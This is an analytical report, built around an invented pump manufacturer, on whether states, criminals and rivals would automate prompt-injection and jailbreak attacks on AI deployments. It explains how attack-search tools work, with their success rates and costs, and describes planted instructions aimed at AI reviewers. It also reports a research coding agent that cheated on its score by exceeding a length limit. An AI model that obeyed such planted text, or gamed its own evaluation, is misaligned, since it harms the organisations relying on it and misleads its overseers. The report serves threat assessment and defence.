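# States, organised criminals and commercial rivals as users of automated attacks on AI deployments

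## What counts as an automated attack on an AI deployment, and who might want one?

A language model is a program that continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies now connect these models to their mail, documents and databases, so a model that can draft a letter can also look up an account or send a file. An *AI deployment* is a language model that an organisation uses, together with the instructions, data connections and tools around it. A deployment that acts through those tools, by sending mail or running code, is an *agent*.

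An attack on an AI deployment is usually text that makes it do something its owner would not accept, such as handing over a file or approving a false invoice. People can write such text by hand, or they can use *automated attack discovery*, which is software that writes candidate attacks, tries them on a system and uses the results to write better ones. Defenders already have it. Google DeepMind tests its own models with a framework of this kind, according to the May 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Whether states, organised criminals and commercial rivals would also build or buy it depends on what it could do for them that their present methods cannot.

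### The parts of a deployment

Pellworth is an invented company. It makes pumps for water utilities, food factories and naval shipyards, employs 600 people, and runs three AI systems.

| System | What it reads | What it can do | Who can put text in front of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail assistant | Staff mailboxes, attachments, calendars, shared files | Summarise, draft and send replies, file documents | Anyone who knows an employee's address |
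| Customer chatbot | Visitors' messages, manuals, order records | Answer questions, look up an order, open a service ticket | Anyone who visits the website |
| Coding agent | Pellworth's source code, bug reports, public software packages | Edit and run code, install packages | Developers, and anyone who files a bug report or publishes a package |

Pellworth rents the models behind these systems from a large developer and supplies the rest itself. Suppose an employee asks the mail assistant what a supplier wanted last week. Ordinary software around the model fetches Pellworth's standing instructions (be brief, never discuss salaries), the employee's question and the supplier's messages, and joins them in that order into one text. The model continues that text. If the continuation contains a tool request in a format the software recognises, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the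 end of the text and calls the model again. The tool's permissions determine what it can reach. Pellworth's assistant works under the employee's login, so it can reach whatever the employee can.

Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that the weaknesses belong to the whole deployment, not just the model. The same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

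### Why a model can be misdirected

The software in an AI deployment joins the operator's instructions and untrusted text into one input, which gives attackers an opening. David C compares this problem to SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model offers no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training the model to give more weight to the operator's instructions or by marking off untrusted text, but David C thinks it very possible that there will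 never be a complete cure. Filters that block known phrases are a weak defence because an attacker can reword the attack.

David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, but on this view a language model is inherently confusable, so it is sensible to assume that anyone who can get text in front of it can use its tools directly. The model should therefore have only a stranger's privileges while it processes a stranger's text. Under this rule, Pellworth's mail assistant could not open shared files while reading outside mail, which would make it much less useful.

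Current models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from an AI-security company, plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded in 2.4% of test cases on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 10.0% on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% on xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor designed its attacks to beat current models and advertises that they do, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a typical criminal would succeed. But the differences between models make Pellworth's choice of supplier very important. Even a 2.4% success rate may not be safe against an attacker who can send a thousand emails, although each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

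### Injection, jailbreak and extraction

*Prompt injection* is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. For example, Pellworth tells its customer-service chatbot to write in plain prose, but a visitor tells it to answer in rhyming couplets, and its next reply about seal replacement is in verse.

In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read later, without touching the system itself. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a request for approval in a CV, where the recruiter's model will read it but the recruiter won't see it. Of Pellworth's three systems, the mail assistant and the coding agent are more exposed to this because most of their work is reading other people's text.

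A *jailbreak* makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might get a chatbot to swear, despite its training, by asking it to play a pirate. Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaks, which breach a safety policy, from prompt injection, in which the system treats an attacker's content as instructions. One attack can do both. People use the terms loosely, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes jailbreaking by false persona as a simple form of prompt injection. The distinction matters to companies because prompt injection need not overcome any safety training. An email could get a mail assistant to forward a spreadsheet, for instance, because forwarding spreadsheets is part of the assistant's job.

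*Model extraction*, or distillation, means querying a model at scale to copy its abilities into another model. A hobbyist could put ten thousand maintenance questions to Pellworth's chatbot and train a small model on the answers. This doesn't misdirect the chatbot, and every question might be one a customer could ask. The loser is whoever owns the abilities, which would normally be the developer Pellworth rents from, unless Pellworth had tuned a model on decades of its own service records. The February issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini.

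### Three activities under one name

Newspapers and security firms use "AI attack" for at least three different things.

One is the use of AI to attack ordinary systems, whose owners need not have any AI themselves. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass break-in using a flaw, unknown to the software's maker, that let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The group had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and develop a way to exploit it.

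Another is the ordinary attack on AI software, in which attackers tamper with code, as they did long before language models existed, rather than fool a model. In March 2026 a criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, a gateway that connects a company's programs to models from different suppliers. The attackers planted a program that stole passwords and access keys, and made money from these through ransomware and extortion gangs.

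The remaining activity is manipulating the model itself. Researchers at Unit 42, a security team, found a scam web page whose code contained text asking AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 Proofpoint article on criminal forums, cites this as a real-world case.

Most of the news is about attackers using AI. In October 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave advice on intrusions carried out with ARTEX and similar agent-based hacking frameworks. The November issue of the group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) opens with attackers who have moved from simple prompting to teams of autonomous agents. These "agentic attacks" are attacks by AI agents, not on them, and the targets are mostly the same servers and accounts as before. They are not evidence that anyone has tried to misdirect Pellworth's mail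 assistant.

The same analysts have reported much less about manipulation. They saw no state hacking group attack a leading model directly in 2025. In May 2026 they judged that attackers had made no breakthrough against the core security logic of such models and were instead targeting the surrounding libraries and connectors. Google has a wide view because it sees activity on Gemini and its Mandiant team investigates break-ins, but it could easily miss a hidden line in an email to another company's assistant.

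This report covers adversaries who might automate the manipulation of models, or combine it with ordinary attacks on AI software. In a combined attack, either part can come first. An intruder who steals Pellworth's gateway keys could use the company's own models to find and collect its sensitive files, a possibility Google Threat Intelligence Group raises in its account of LiteLLM. Or a poisoned bug report could lead the coding agent to install a malicious package, after which the intrusion would proceed like any other.

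Attacks can also be automated to different degrees. Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. As Proofpoint describes them, these tools automate placing instructions in this content. The spread of software that also tests each attempt against a model and learns from the failures is a more serious concern.

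### Who the adversaries are

*State-linked groups* are hackers whom a government employs, directs or tolerates. They might want Pellworth's drawings of shipyard equipment, or a way into the water utilities it serves, and they can wait years for either. A public accusation does them little harm, less than losing a secret method or a hard-won foothold.

*Organised criminals* want money, and an operation has to pay for itself before long. They tolerate a high risk of detection because they fear arrest rather than discovery, and a victim of extortion learns of the attack anyway.

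A *commercial rival* is a company, or someone it hires, that seeks a competitor's secrets or a market advantage. Pellworth's rivals would like its price lists and bids. A rival may have more money than any gang, but it employs few hackers, and the courts can reach its directors and bank accounts, so it is less able to withstand exposure than a state or a gang. Extraction carries less risk of exposure because it looks so much like ordinary use. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026) calls extraction "a type of corporate espionage" and reports frequent attempts by private companies around the world.

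Resources need a finer measure than "large" or "small". The American research organisation RAND (2024), in a study of how to keep thieves from stealing AI models, drew up five levels of "operational capacity". Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, use the same levels:

| Level | People and time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Examples |
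|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
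| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

The levels grade operations rather than organisations. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but the same state can also assign a single contractor to an OC2 job. Each level includes all the capabilities of the levels below it. The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5.

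Criminal syndicates and industrial spies are both in OC3, so Pellworth cannot use the scale to work out which of the two it faces. It would have to judge that from their goals and from who could risk being caught. RAND also built the scale around the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and left out prompt injection unless it causes code to run. The scale therefore measures what an adversary can spend but does not predict who will attack a chatbot.

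The levels may also be becoming outdated, because they are defined by people and weeks of work, and AI now does some of that work. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reports that criminals and state-sponsored attackers increasingly use AI to automate and expand their operations. An OC2 budget probably buys more than it did in 2024, but nobody has updated the table to show how much more.

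### Motive, means, opportunity and the cheaper method

Whether an adversary would automate attacks on AI deployments depends on the answers to four questions. Would success bring something the adversary wants? Can it build, buy or borrow the software and the skill to run it? Can it get text to a deployment that holds something valuable, and try often enough for automation to help? Would a cheaper method get the same result?

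For a criminal who wants Pellworth to pay a false invoice, the first three answers are easy. The money is real, generators of hidden instructions are on sale, and the mail assistant reads whatever arrives. The fourth is harder, because the criminal could simply write to the accounts department instead. Proofpoint's researchers suspect that criminals have turned to AI systems more slowly than many security leaders expected because deceiving people still works very well and they have little reason to change.

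The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted reached a similar conclusion about a related problem, how an attacker might steal research secrets from an AI developer. They rated exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and the deception of staff as feasible even at OC1, because these methods rely on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. Pellworth is unlikely to be more careful than an AI laboratory.

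The comparison is more complicated for states because, as RAND observes, a state that has already built a capability can use it again at a small marginal cost. This applies well to software that searches for attacks. An agency that had built it to attack one ministry's assistant could use it against Pellworth's for little more than the cost of running it, even if a well-placed bribe would have been cheaper than building the software from scratch.

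## How do tools that find attacks automatically work, and what do they cost?

Tools that find attacks automatically work by trial and error, scoring each attempt and using the score to write the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes most adaptive attacks on language models as following this loop, including those that people carry out by hand.

Suppose Pellworth's security staff want to know whether an email could get the mail assistant to forward a price list. They set up a copy of the assistant with an invented mailbox and let a program write the emails. After each one, a second program checks whether the assistant has sent the list. The first twenty emails achieve nothing. The twenty-first gets the assistant to draft the forwarding message but not send it, so the program writes its next ten emails as variations on that one. The program can repeat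 this process all night, and nobody has to understand why a particular wording works.

The tools differ mainly in how they produce the next candidate attack, which determines what access they need and how much they cost. Researchers often compare them on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent working with office files, a bank account, travel bookings and a chat service. Each test case pairs an ordinary request, such as paying a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as paying a different account. A program then checks the simulated bank to see whether the money moved.

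### Gradient search

Gradient search requires the target model's weights. The attacker chooses a reply that would mean success, such as the opening words of a message agreeing to the request, and adds a short string of tokens to the text the model will read. The software then tries to make the chosen reply more likely by reducing this quantity, called the loss:

L(x) = −Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

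Here x is the whole input, including the added string, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the chosen reply. With the model's weights, the software can calculate a gradient, which estimates how the loss would change if it swapped any token in the string for another. It tests the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. The standard method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Nasr and colleagues report that it usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, which is 256,000 queries to produce 20 tokens.

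In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tested GCG, which uses a model's gradient to search for attack text, on 80 AgentDojo cases. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the attacks succeeded in 23.0% of trials, and each search took about an hour and a half on one H200, a high-end graphics processor (GPU). When they replaced the gradient with random choices on two of the four task sets, the attacks did no worse, succeeding about 33% of the time compared with 25% with the gradient. GCG needs the model's weights only to compute the gradient, which seems to have contributed little here.

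Pellworth rents closed models, so an attacker using this method would have to find a string on an open-weight model and hope that it also worked on Pellworth's. Hofer and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with strings that had already worked on Qwen3-4B. The strings succeeded in 22% to 36% of trials on larger Qwen models, under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strings optimised against several models at once might transfer better, but the researchers used only one small source model.

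### Search by an attacker model

A language model can also write candidate attacks in ordinary sentences. This method needs only the target's responses, not its weights. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an attacker model writes several versions of an attack, and a judge model scores the target's response to each. The software discards the low-scoring versions, and the attacker model writes variations on the rest.

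TAP beat GCG in the same tests, succeeding 44.6% of the time against Qwen3-4B and taking about 0.6 hours per search. Against GPT-5, it succeeded only 4.5% of the time. Hofer and colleagues also searched for a single wording that would work across many tasks, and this did just as well on average (45.2% against Qwen3-4B and 4.7% against GPT-5). In 30% of the GPT-5 cases, it succeeded at least once in four separate attempts, so a model with an average below 5% can still be vulnerable in a fair number of cases.

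The attacker model's ability made a large difference. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the single wording succeeded in only 10.7% of trials on Qwen3-4B. GPT-5-mini also refused much of the work, and sometimes wrote injections that warned the target not to trust them. Refusals and empty outputs spoiled about 47% of its results at first, and still 23% after the researchers changed the set-up.

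*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a very short search of six rounds. In each round, an attacker model gets a ranked list of earlier attempts with their success counts, guesses what is stopping attempts from succeeding, and writes a new one. The model is given neither the agent's replies nor the user's request, so one text has to work for several different requests.

AutoDojo's texts succeeded in 52.4% of cases on an undefended GPT-4o-mini, against 23.1% for the best of four earlier methods with the same number of trials. GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and the results with defences are more informative. PIGuard, a filter that removes sentences resembling injected instructions, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but AutoDojo still succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Its success rate was lower on stronger models with the same filter, at 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8.2% on DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

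Increasing the search from two rounds to twelve raised AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard only slightly, from 26.0% to 30.8%. How specific the user's request was mattered much more. When the user told GPT-4o-mini exactly what to do, AutoDojo got past PIGuard in 17.3% of cases, compared with 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document. An employee at Pellworth who asks the mail assistant to "deal with whatever the supplier needs" is therefore taking a bigger risk than one who asks it to pay a particular sum to a particular account.

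*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) aims to find a variety of attacks. Its attacker model works through a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, writes one line for each, and then reworks the failures using a judge's diagnosis, for up to 529 attempts per case. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open-weight model, it succeeded in 42.9% of AgentDojo cases, using 31 of the catalogue's 34 broader techniques. A version that instead rewrote the benchmark's own best attack succeeded in 68.2% of cases but used only 20 techniques. Variety would help a defender who trains a model on attacks, but a thief needs only one attack that works.

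### Training an attacker model

These searches start almost from scratch for each new case. The alternative is to train an attacker model once, after which it can write a good attack on the first or second try. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a reward for the successful ones, and becomes more likely to produce similar outputs.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, trained a small open-weight model with 4 billion parameters. For each training case it wrote 15 candidates, and each earned a reward of 1 if the target obeyed and 0 if it did not. A standard algorithm turns the rewards into a weight for each candidate:

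Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the candidate's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. If one candidate in 15 succeeds, it gets a weight of about +3.7 and each of the others gets about −0.27, so training moves the model towards the successful candidate. If all 15 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Against a well-defended target, nearly every group fails entirely, and when a candidate does succeed, the model tends to repeat it and stop exploring. PISmith rewards variety while successes are rare and gives those successes extra weight.

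The main target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open-weight model trained to resist prompt injection. An attacker trained with the standard algorithm succeeded in 5% of single attempts, averaged over 13 benchmarks. PISmith's attacker succeeded in 87%, and in nearly every case within ten attempts, although it had trained on only 100 examples from one benchmark. TAP's success rate was 11%. On AgentDojo, a harder benchmark, PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5-nano, a small closed model, and in 52% after training on a wider range of tasks. A low success rate may therefore reflect an attacker's narrow training as much as a target's strength.

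The training took 100 cases × 10 passes × 15 candidates, or 15,000 queries to the target. TAP needed no training and averaged 48.3 queries per case. Yin and colleagues then let PISmith make ten attempts per case, so for n cases the two methods use the same number of queries when

15,000 + 10n = 48.3n

which gives n ≈ 392. Someone who wants one thing from one company would use about 300 times as many queries by training first. The training becomes worthwhile for someone with hundreds of targets, or when search alone hardly ever succeeds, as it did against Meta-SecAlign.

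A trained attacker can succeed against models it wasn't trained on, but much more often against some than others. Damianakis and Psounis tested *Climbing the Hill*, an attacker that other researchers had trained in three stages against increasingly resistant OpenAI models. Against Qwen3.6-35B, which wasn't used in training, it succeeded in 42.6% of cases on the first attempt and 84.1% within 41 attempts. Against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, it succeeded in 5 of 97 cases.

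### Coding agents that write attack algorithms

People designed all the methods above. *Claudini* (2026), a paper by researchers at several institutions, including the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and Imperial College London, describes an experiment in giving that job to a coding agent. The agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of more than 30 published methods, mostly from the gradient family, and a script that scores any new method on a fixed computing budget. It then read the results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and checked the score, repeating this cycle about a hundred times. The algorithms, rather than the agent itself, generated the attack texts.

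The researchers tested the new algorithms on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best new algorithm got 80% of 40 harmful test queries past the screen, compared with 48% for the best published one. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger relative of PISmith's main target, a new algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The agent had developed that algorithm by trying to make three unrelated models print random tokens.

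This is transfer of an algorithm rather than an attack. Producing each attack text still required Meta-SecAlign's own weights, so nobody could run the algorithm on the closed models that Pellworth rents. The attacks also aimed only to make the model print one fixed word, a much simpler goal than getting an agent to make a payment with the right details.

The agent mostly recombined known methods. When it started with GCG alone instead of the full library, its best loss was 2.12 rather than 0.12. In one run, after about 95 versions, it began to improve its score by cheating, for example by exceeding the string's length limit, which did not help on the test queries. *Claudini* nevertheless treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. This seems right, because the agent beat all the published methods by little more than mixing and tuning them. An adversary could plausibly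 use a similar agent to develop attacks that need only the target model's responses, though the experiment did not test this.

### What the computing costs

The table estimates costs by multiplying published computing times by an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. The times in the first four rows come from Hofer and colleagues, and those in the last two come from Damianakis and Psounis, who used different and mostly cheaper GPUs.

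| Job | GPU-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, one search for one task | 0.6 | $1.80 |
| GCG, one search for one task | 1.5 | $4.50 |
| TAP, one wording for 18 tasks | 2.4 | $7.20 |
| GCG, one string for 18 tasks | 21.9 | $66 |
| Training *Climbing the Hill* | about 78 | $234 |
| AutoPI, up to 529 attempts on each of 946 cases | about 96 | $288 |

Damianakis and Psounis estimated the 78 GPU-hours by repeating one of the three training stages on their own machines, which took 13 hours on two GPUs, and multiplying by three. *Claudini* reports computing operations instead of hours. If a GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is optimistic, one attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B would take about 40 minutes and cost $2. The hundred experiments that produced the algorithm would take about 35 GPU-hours and cost $105 if each used its full compute budget on all five practice targets.

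The table leaves out fees for closed models, which can easily exceed the GPU bill. *Climbing the Hill* needed about 90,000 calls to its targets and trained its released version against paid models. At five cents per call, the total would be $4,500, compared with $750 for PISmith's 15,000 training queries and $2.40 for TAP's 48. The five-cent price is another assumption, since an agent that reads long documents costs more per call than one that answers a short question.

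On RAND's scale of attackers, the GPU costs fit within a lone hobbyist's $1,000 budget, and training against paid models fits within a single professional's $10,000 budget. Labour is probably the largest expense, because someone has to build the test environment, choose the goals and notice when the results are wrong. A skilled engineer's monthly salary would exceed every figure in the table.

### Repeated attempts

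Cheap attempts seem to make success almost certain. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that they all fail. With p = 1% and n = 100, the chance of failing every time is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of success. After 300 attempts it is 95%.

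Real attempts on one target are not independent, because they hit the same model with the same instructions and the same filter. Whatever stopped the first attempt will probably stop the next one. Against GPT-5-nano on AgentDojo, the original version of PISmith succeeded in 24% of single attempts. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would succeed in 94% of cases, but the real figure was 38%. The gap is wider for Claude Haiku 5.5, where Damianakis and Psounis broke 4 of 97 cases at the first attempt and only 6 after as many as 529 attempts on each. With a 4% chance every time, they would have broken all of them.

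An average success rate of 1% could mean that each email has a 1% chance of working on any mailbox, or that every email works on one mailbox in a hundred and none works on the rest. In the second case, a hundred emails to Pellworth have a 1% chance of success in total, while one email to each of a hundred randomly chosen companies still has a 63% chance of finding at least one victim. Repeated attempts against one company are therefore less likely to succeed than the formula predicts. Attempts spread over many companies may do nearly as well as it predicts, provided that the companies don't all use the same product with the same defences. Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, since the search loop is meant to make later attempts better than earlier ones.

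The formula also assumes that nobody is watching. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting someone who then puts a stop to the attack. The chance of succeeding before that happens, however many attempts the attacker is willing to make, is

p / (p + d(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure has a 5% chance of raising an alarm, an attacker who keeps trying has about a 17% chance of succeeding before an alarm is raised. Even if only one failure in a hundred raises an alarm, the chance never rises much above 50%. An employee might raise the alarm after opening one of the odd emails, or the assistant might mention the strange instructions in its summary. In a benchmark, failures never raise an alarm. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge this, and also that a real attacker rarely knows the target deployment. They conclude that their numbers are biased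 in the attacker's favour.

### From twelve broken defences to current models

The best-known evidence that automated attacks work dates from October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat it, adapted it and gave it plenty of computing time. These attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, one that marks off untrusted text and one that repeats the user's request after it. An automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against the same two. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants, who found a successful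 attack for every scenario.

The researchers tested whether each defence could be broken at all, and deliberately did not measure how hard it was. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no real security. That is a sensible standard for a defence, but it is little help in predicting whether a criminal would bother to attack. The tests covered add-on defences and specially trained research models, and developers have since put much more effort into training their main models to resist prompt injection.

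The 2026 results are more mixed. None of the four adaptive attackers that Damianakis and Psounis tried broke more than 6.2% of the Haiku 5.5 cases, and TAP's success rate against GPT-5, a 2025 model, was below 5%. The 90% figures therefore should not be applied to these models. But a mid-sized open-weight model wrote most of the attacks in the Haiku test, and the results with GPT-5-mini suggest that a stronger model would write more effective ones. The researchers did not test the strongest models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, because hundreds of attempts per case with four attackers would have exceeded their budget.

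Other current models did worse. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker over 150 attempts in 60% of tool-use scenarios. When the attacker concentrated on a single technique, the model withstood it in only 36%, so the general attacker had missed a weakness. A good result for one model is weak evidence about the others, as PromptArmor's benchmark also showed.

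Defences that limit what an agent may do, whatever it reads, have stopped attacks better than filters. Ma and colleagues found that CaMeL, which checks where each piece of data came from before it allows an action, was the most effective of the ten defences they tested. Rewording an injection does not get it past such a defence if the defence's rules are right. However, CaMeL also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

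### What is still scarce

The search loop is no longer hard to obtain, because researchers have published the code for several of these tools, computing is cheap, and coding agents can do some of the specialist work. An attacker still has to obtain three things that a benchmark provides.

An attacker needs the target, or a realistic copy of it, to test on. Pellworth's customer chatbot can be tested directly, because any visitor can type something and read the reply. To copy the mail assistant, an attacker could rent the same model, and perhaps buy the same product if Pellworth uses a standard one, but would have to guess its instructions, filters and permissions. An attack developed on an inaccurate copy may fail on the real assistant. Hofer and colleagues optimised a wording for GPT-5 on office, banking and chat tasks, then tried it on travel bookings, where it never worked. Similar wordings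 did carry over to travel on the weaker Qwen3-4B.

These tools also need a reliable way to score their attempts. The judge model in the TAP experiments caught every real success but also reported many false ones. Only 52% of the successes it reported on Qwen3-4B were real, and 29% on GPT-5, so much of the search went into improving attacks that did not work. An attacker who can see the outcome directly is better off. For example, Ma and colleagues point out that a thief who redirects payments can count the ones that arrive. Knowing which attempts succeeded may be enough feedback. When Ma and colleagues also told their attacker model why each attempt had failed, its success rate against PIGuard fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. It got better at passing the filter but worse at persuading the agent. However, a thief who receives no payment can't tell whether the model ignored the email, a filter removed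 it or nobody asked the assistant to read it. At a 1% success rate, the first useful signal takes a hundred attempts on average.

The attacker also needs a way to deliver the text. Benchmarks put it in a document that the agent will open during its task, and AutoPI's search leaves this step out. An email to Pellworth has to get through the spam filter, and then an employee has to make a request that leads the assistant to read it while the assistant can access the right files and send them out. If half of such emails get through, the assistant reads a fifth of those under these conditions, and the attack then works 6% of the time, the overall success rate is 0.6%, or about one email in 170. The injection tools sold in criminal forums mostly automate placing the text, and someone with a supplier's stolen mailbox could improve the first two rates without any search software.

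## Would states build these tools?

A leading state could easily build software that searches for attacks on AI systems, because the computing is cheap and researchers have published much of the code. The software can't supply realistic copies of the targets' systems or get text in front of the real ones, but a state could build the copies and pay people to deliver the text. Its decision to do so would depend on what it could gain beyond what stolen passwords already give it.

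### What a state could want

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' basic goals but highly likely to help them work faster and on a larger scale. States would therefore probably want the same kinds of things from an AI system that they already steal.

States steal a lot of documents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, labelled GTG-20006 by the company, that copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone components. The group also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. Pellworth's drawings of shipyard equipment would interest a similar group, and its mail assistant can search for and access them. But planted text gives a spy only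 narrow control of the assistant. One successful email might retrieve one file, whereas a stolen login opens the whole mailbox, so the assistant is more useful to a spy who already knows which drawing to ask for.

A coding agent could give an attacker a foothold. Suppose Pellworth's developers also write the software that controls its pumps. An attacker who got the coding agent to install a malicious package could alter that software, which could then reach water utilities in a routine update. States want this sort of access for sabotage as well as spying. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the UK and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid that could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

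North Korea's hackers also want money. In 2024 the NCSC listed raising revenue to get round sanctions among their continuing priorities. An agent that can pay invoices is a target in itself for them, as it would be for a criminal gang.

A state might also want to change what an AI system tells its users. If a foreign ministry's assistant summarises news from the web, planted pages could bias the summaries. Influence operators already produce suitable material in bulk. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, to a French advertising agency, and found no evidence that a government directed the work. The agency was writing for human readers and search rankings. Hardly anyone seems to have read the articles, but an assistant that searches the web could still read them.

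Stopping an AI system from working is simpler than distorting its answers. Security teams use language models to examine suspicious programs, and an attacker can hide text in a program to stop the model from completing its analysis. A Russia-aligned group has already tried this.

### Agencies, contractors and aligned groups

An intelligence service has its own staff, can keep a tool secret for years and doesn't need to make a profit. GTG-20006 probably belongs to one. Anthropic considers GTG-20006's activity consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. GTG-20006 had its own Windows malware, a phone-hacking kit, a phishing platform and a console for managing hijacked accounts.

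A contractor paid by the job or by the tool has a reason to build something once and sell it to several customers. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, says companies selling intrusion tools will almost certainly add AI to their products.

It can be hard to tell who is a contractor. Anthropic describes an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking people who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. The group scouted foreign government networks and collected military documents that matched Chinese intelligence priorities, but its hands-on intrusion work targeted victims inside China. Anthropic does not name any agency that gave the group orders. Its members may have been contractors,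 or students who hoped to become contractors.

Other groups serve a state's interests without any visible chain of command. Analysts often call them "aligned" with a country, which leaves open whether anyone pays or directs them. These groups have the least reason to spend a year building software, since they can't count on a budget for the next year.

### AI as the means of attack

Most public evidence about states and AI concerns attacks on ordinary systems. It helps show whether states could automate attacks on models, but not whether they have.

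In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean group, had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check whether code for exploiting them worked. Google's analysts thought that the group could not practically manage so many exploits without AI. This automated trial and error resembles the search for attacks on an AI model. But an exploit for ordinary software usually works or fails in the same way each time, while a prompt injection may work on one run and fail on the next, so APT45 would have to learn a different way of scoring its attempts.

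The same analysts found a suspected China-linked group using two openly available testing agents against a technology company in Japan and a well-known East Asian security business. Hexstrike kept a running record of the systems each target had exposed and chose the next tool to use on them. Strix looked for flaws and confirmed them. The group's use of these agents, even against a security business, suggests that states may borrow such tools rather than build them. Google did not report whether the group broke in.

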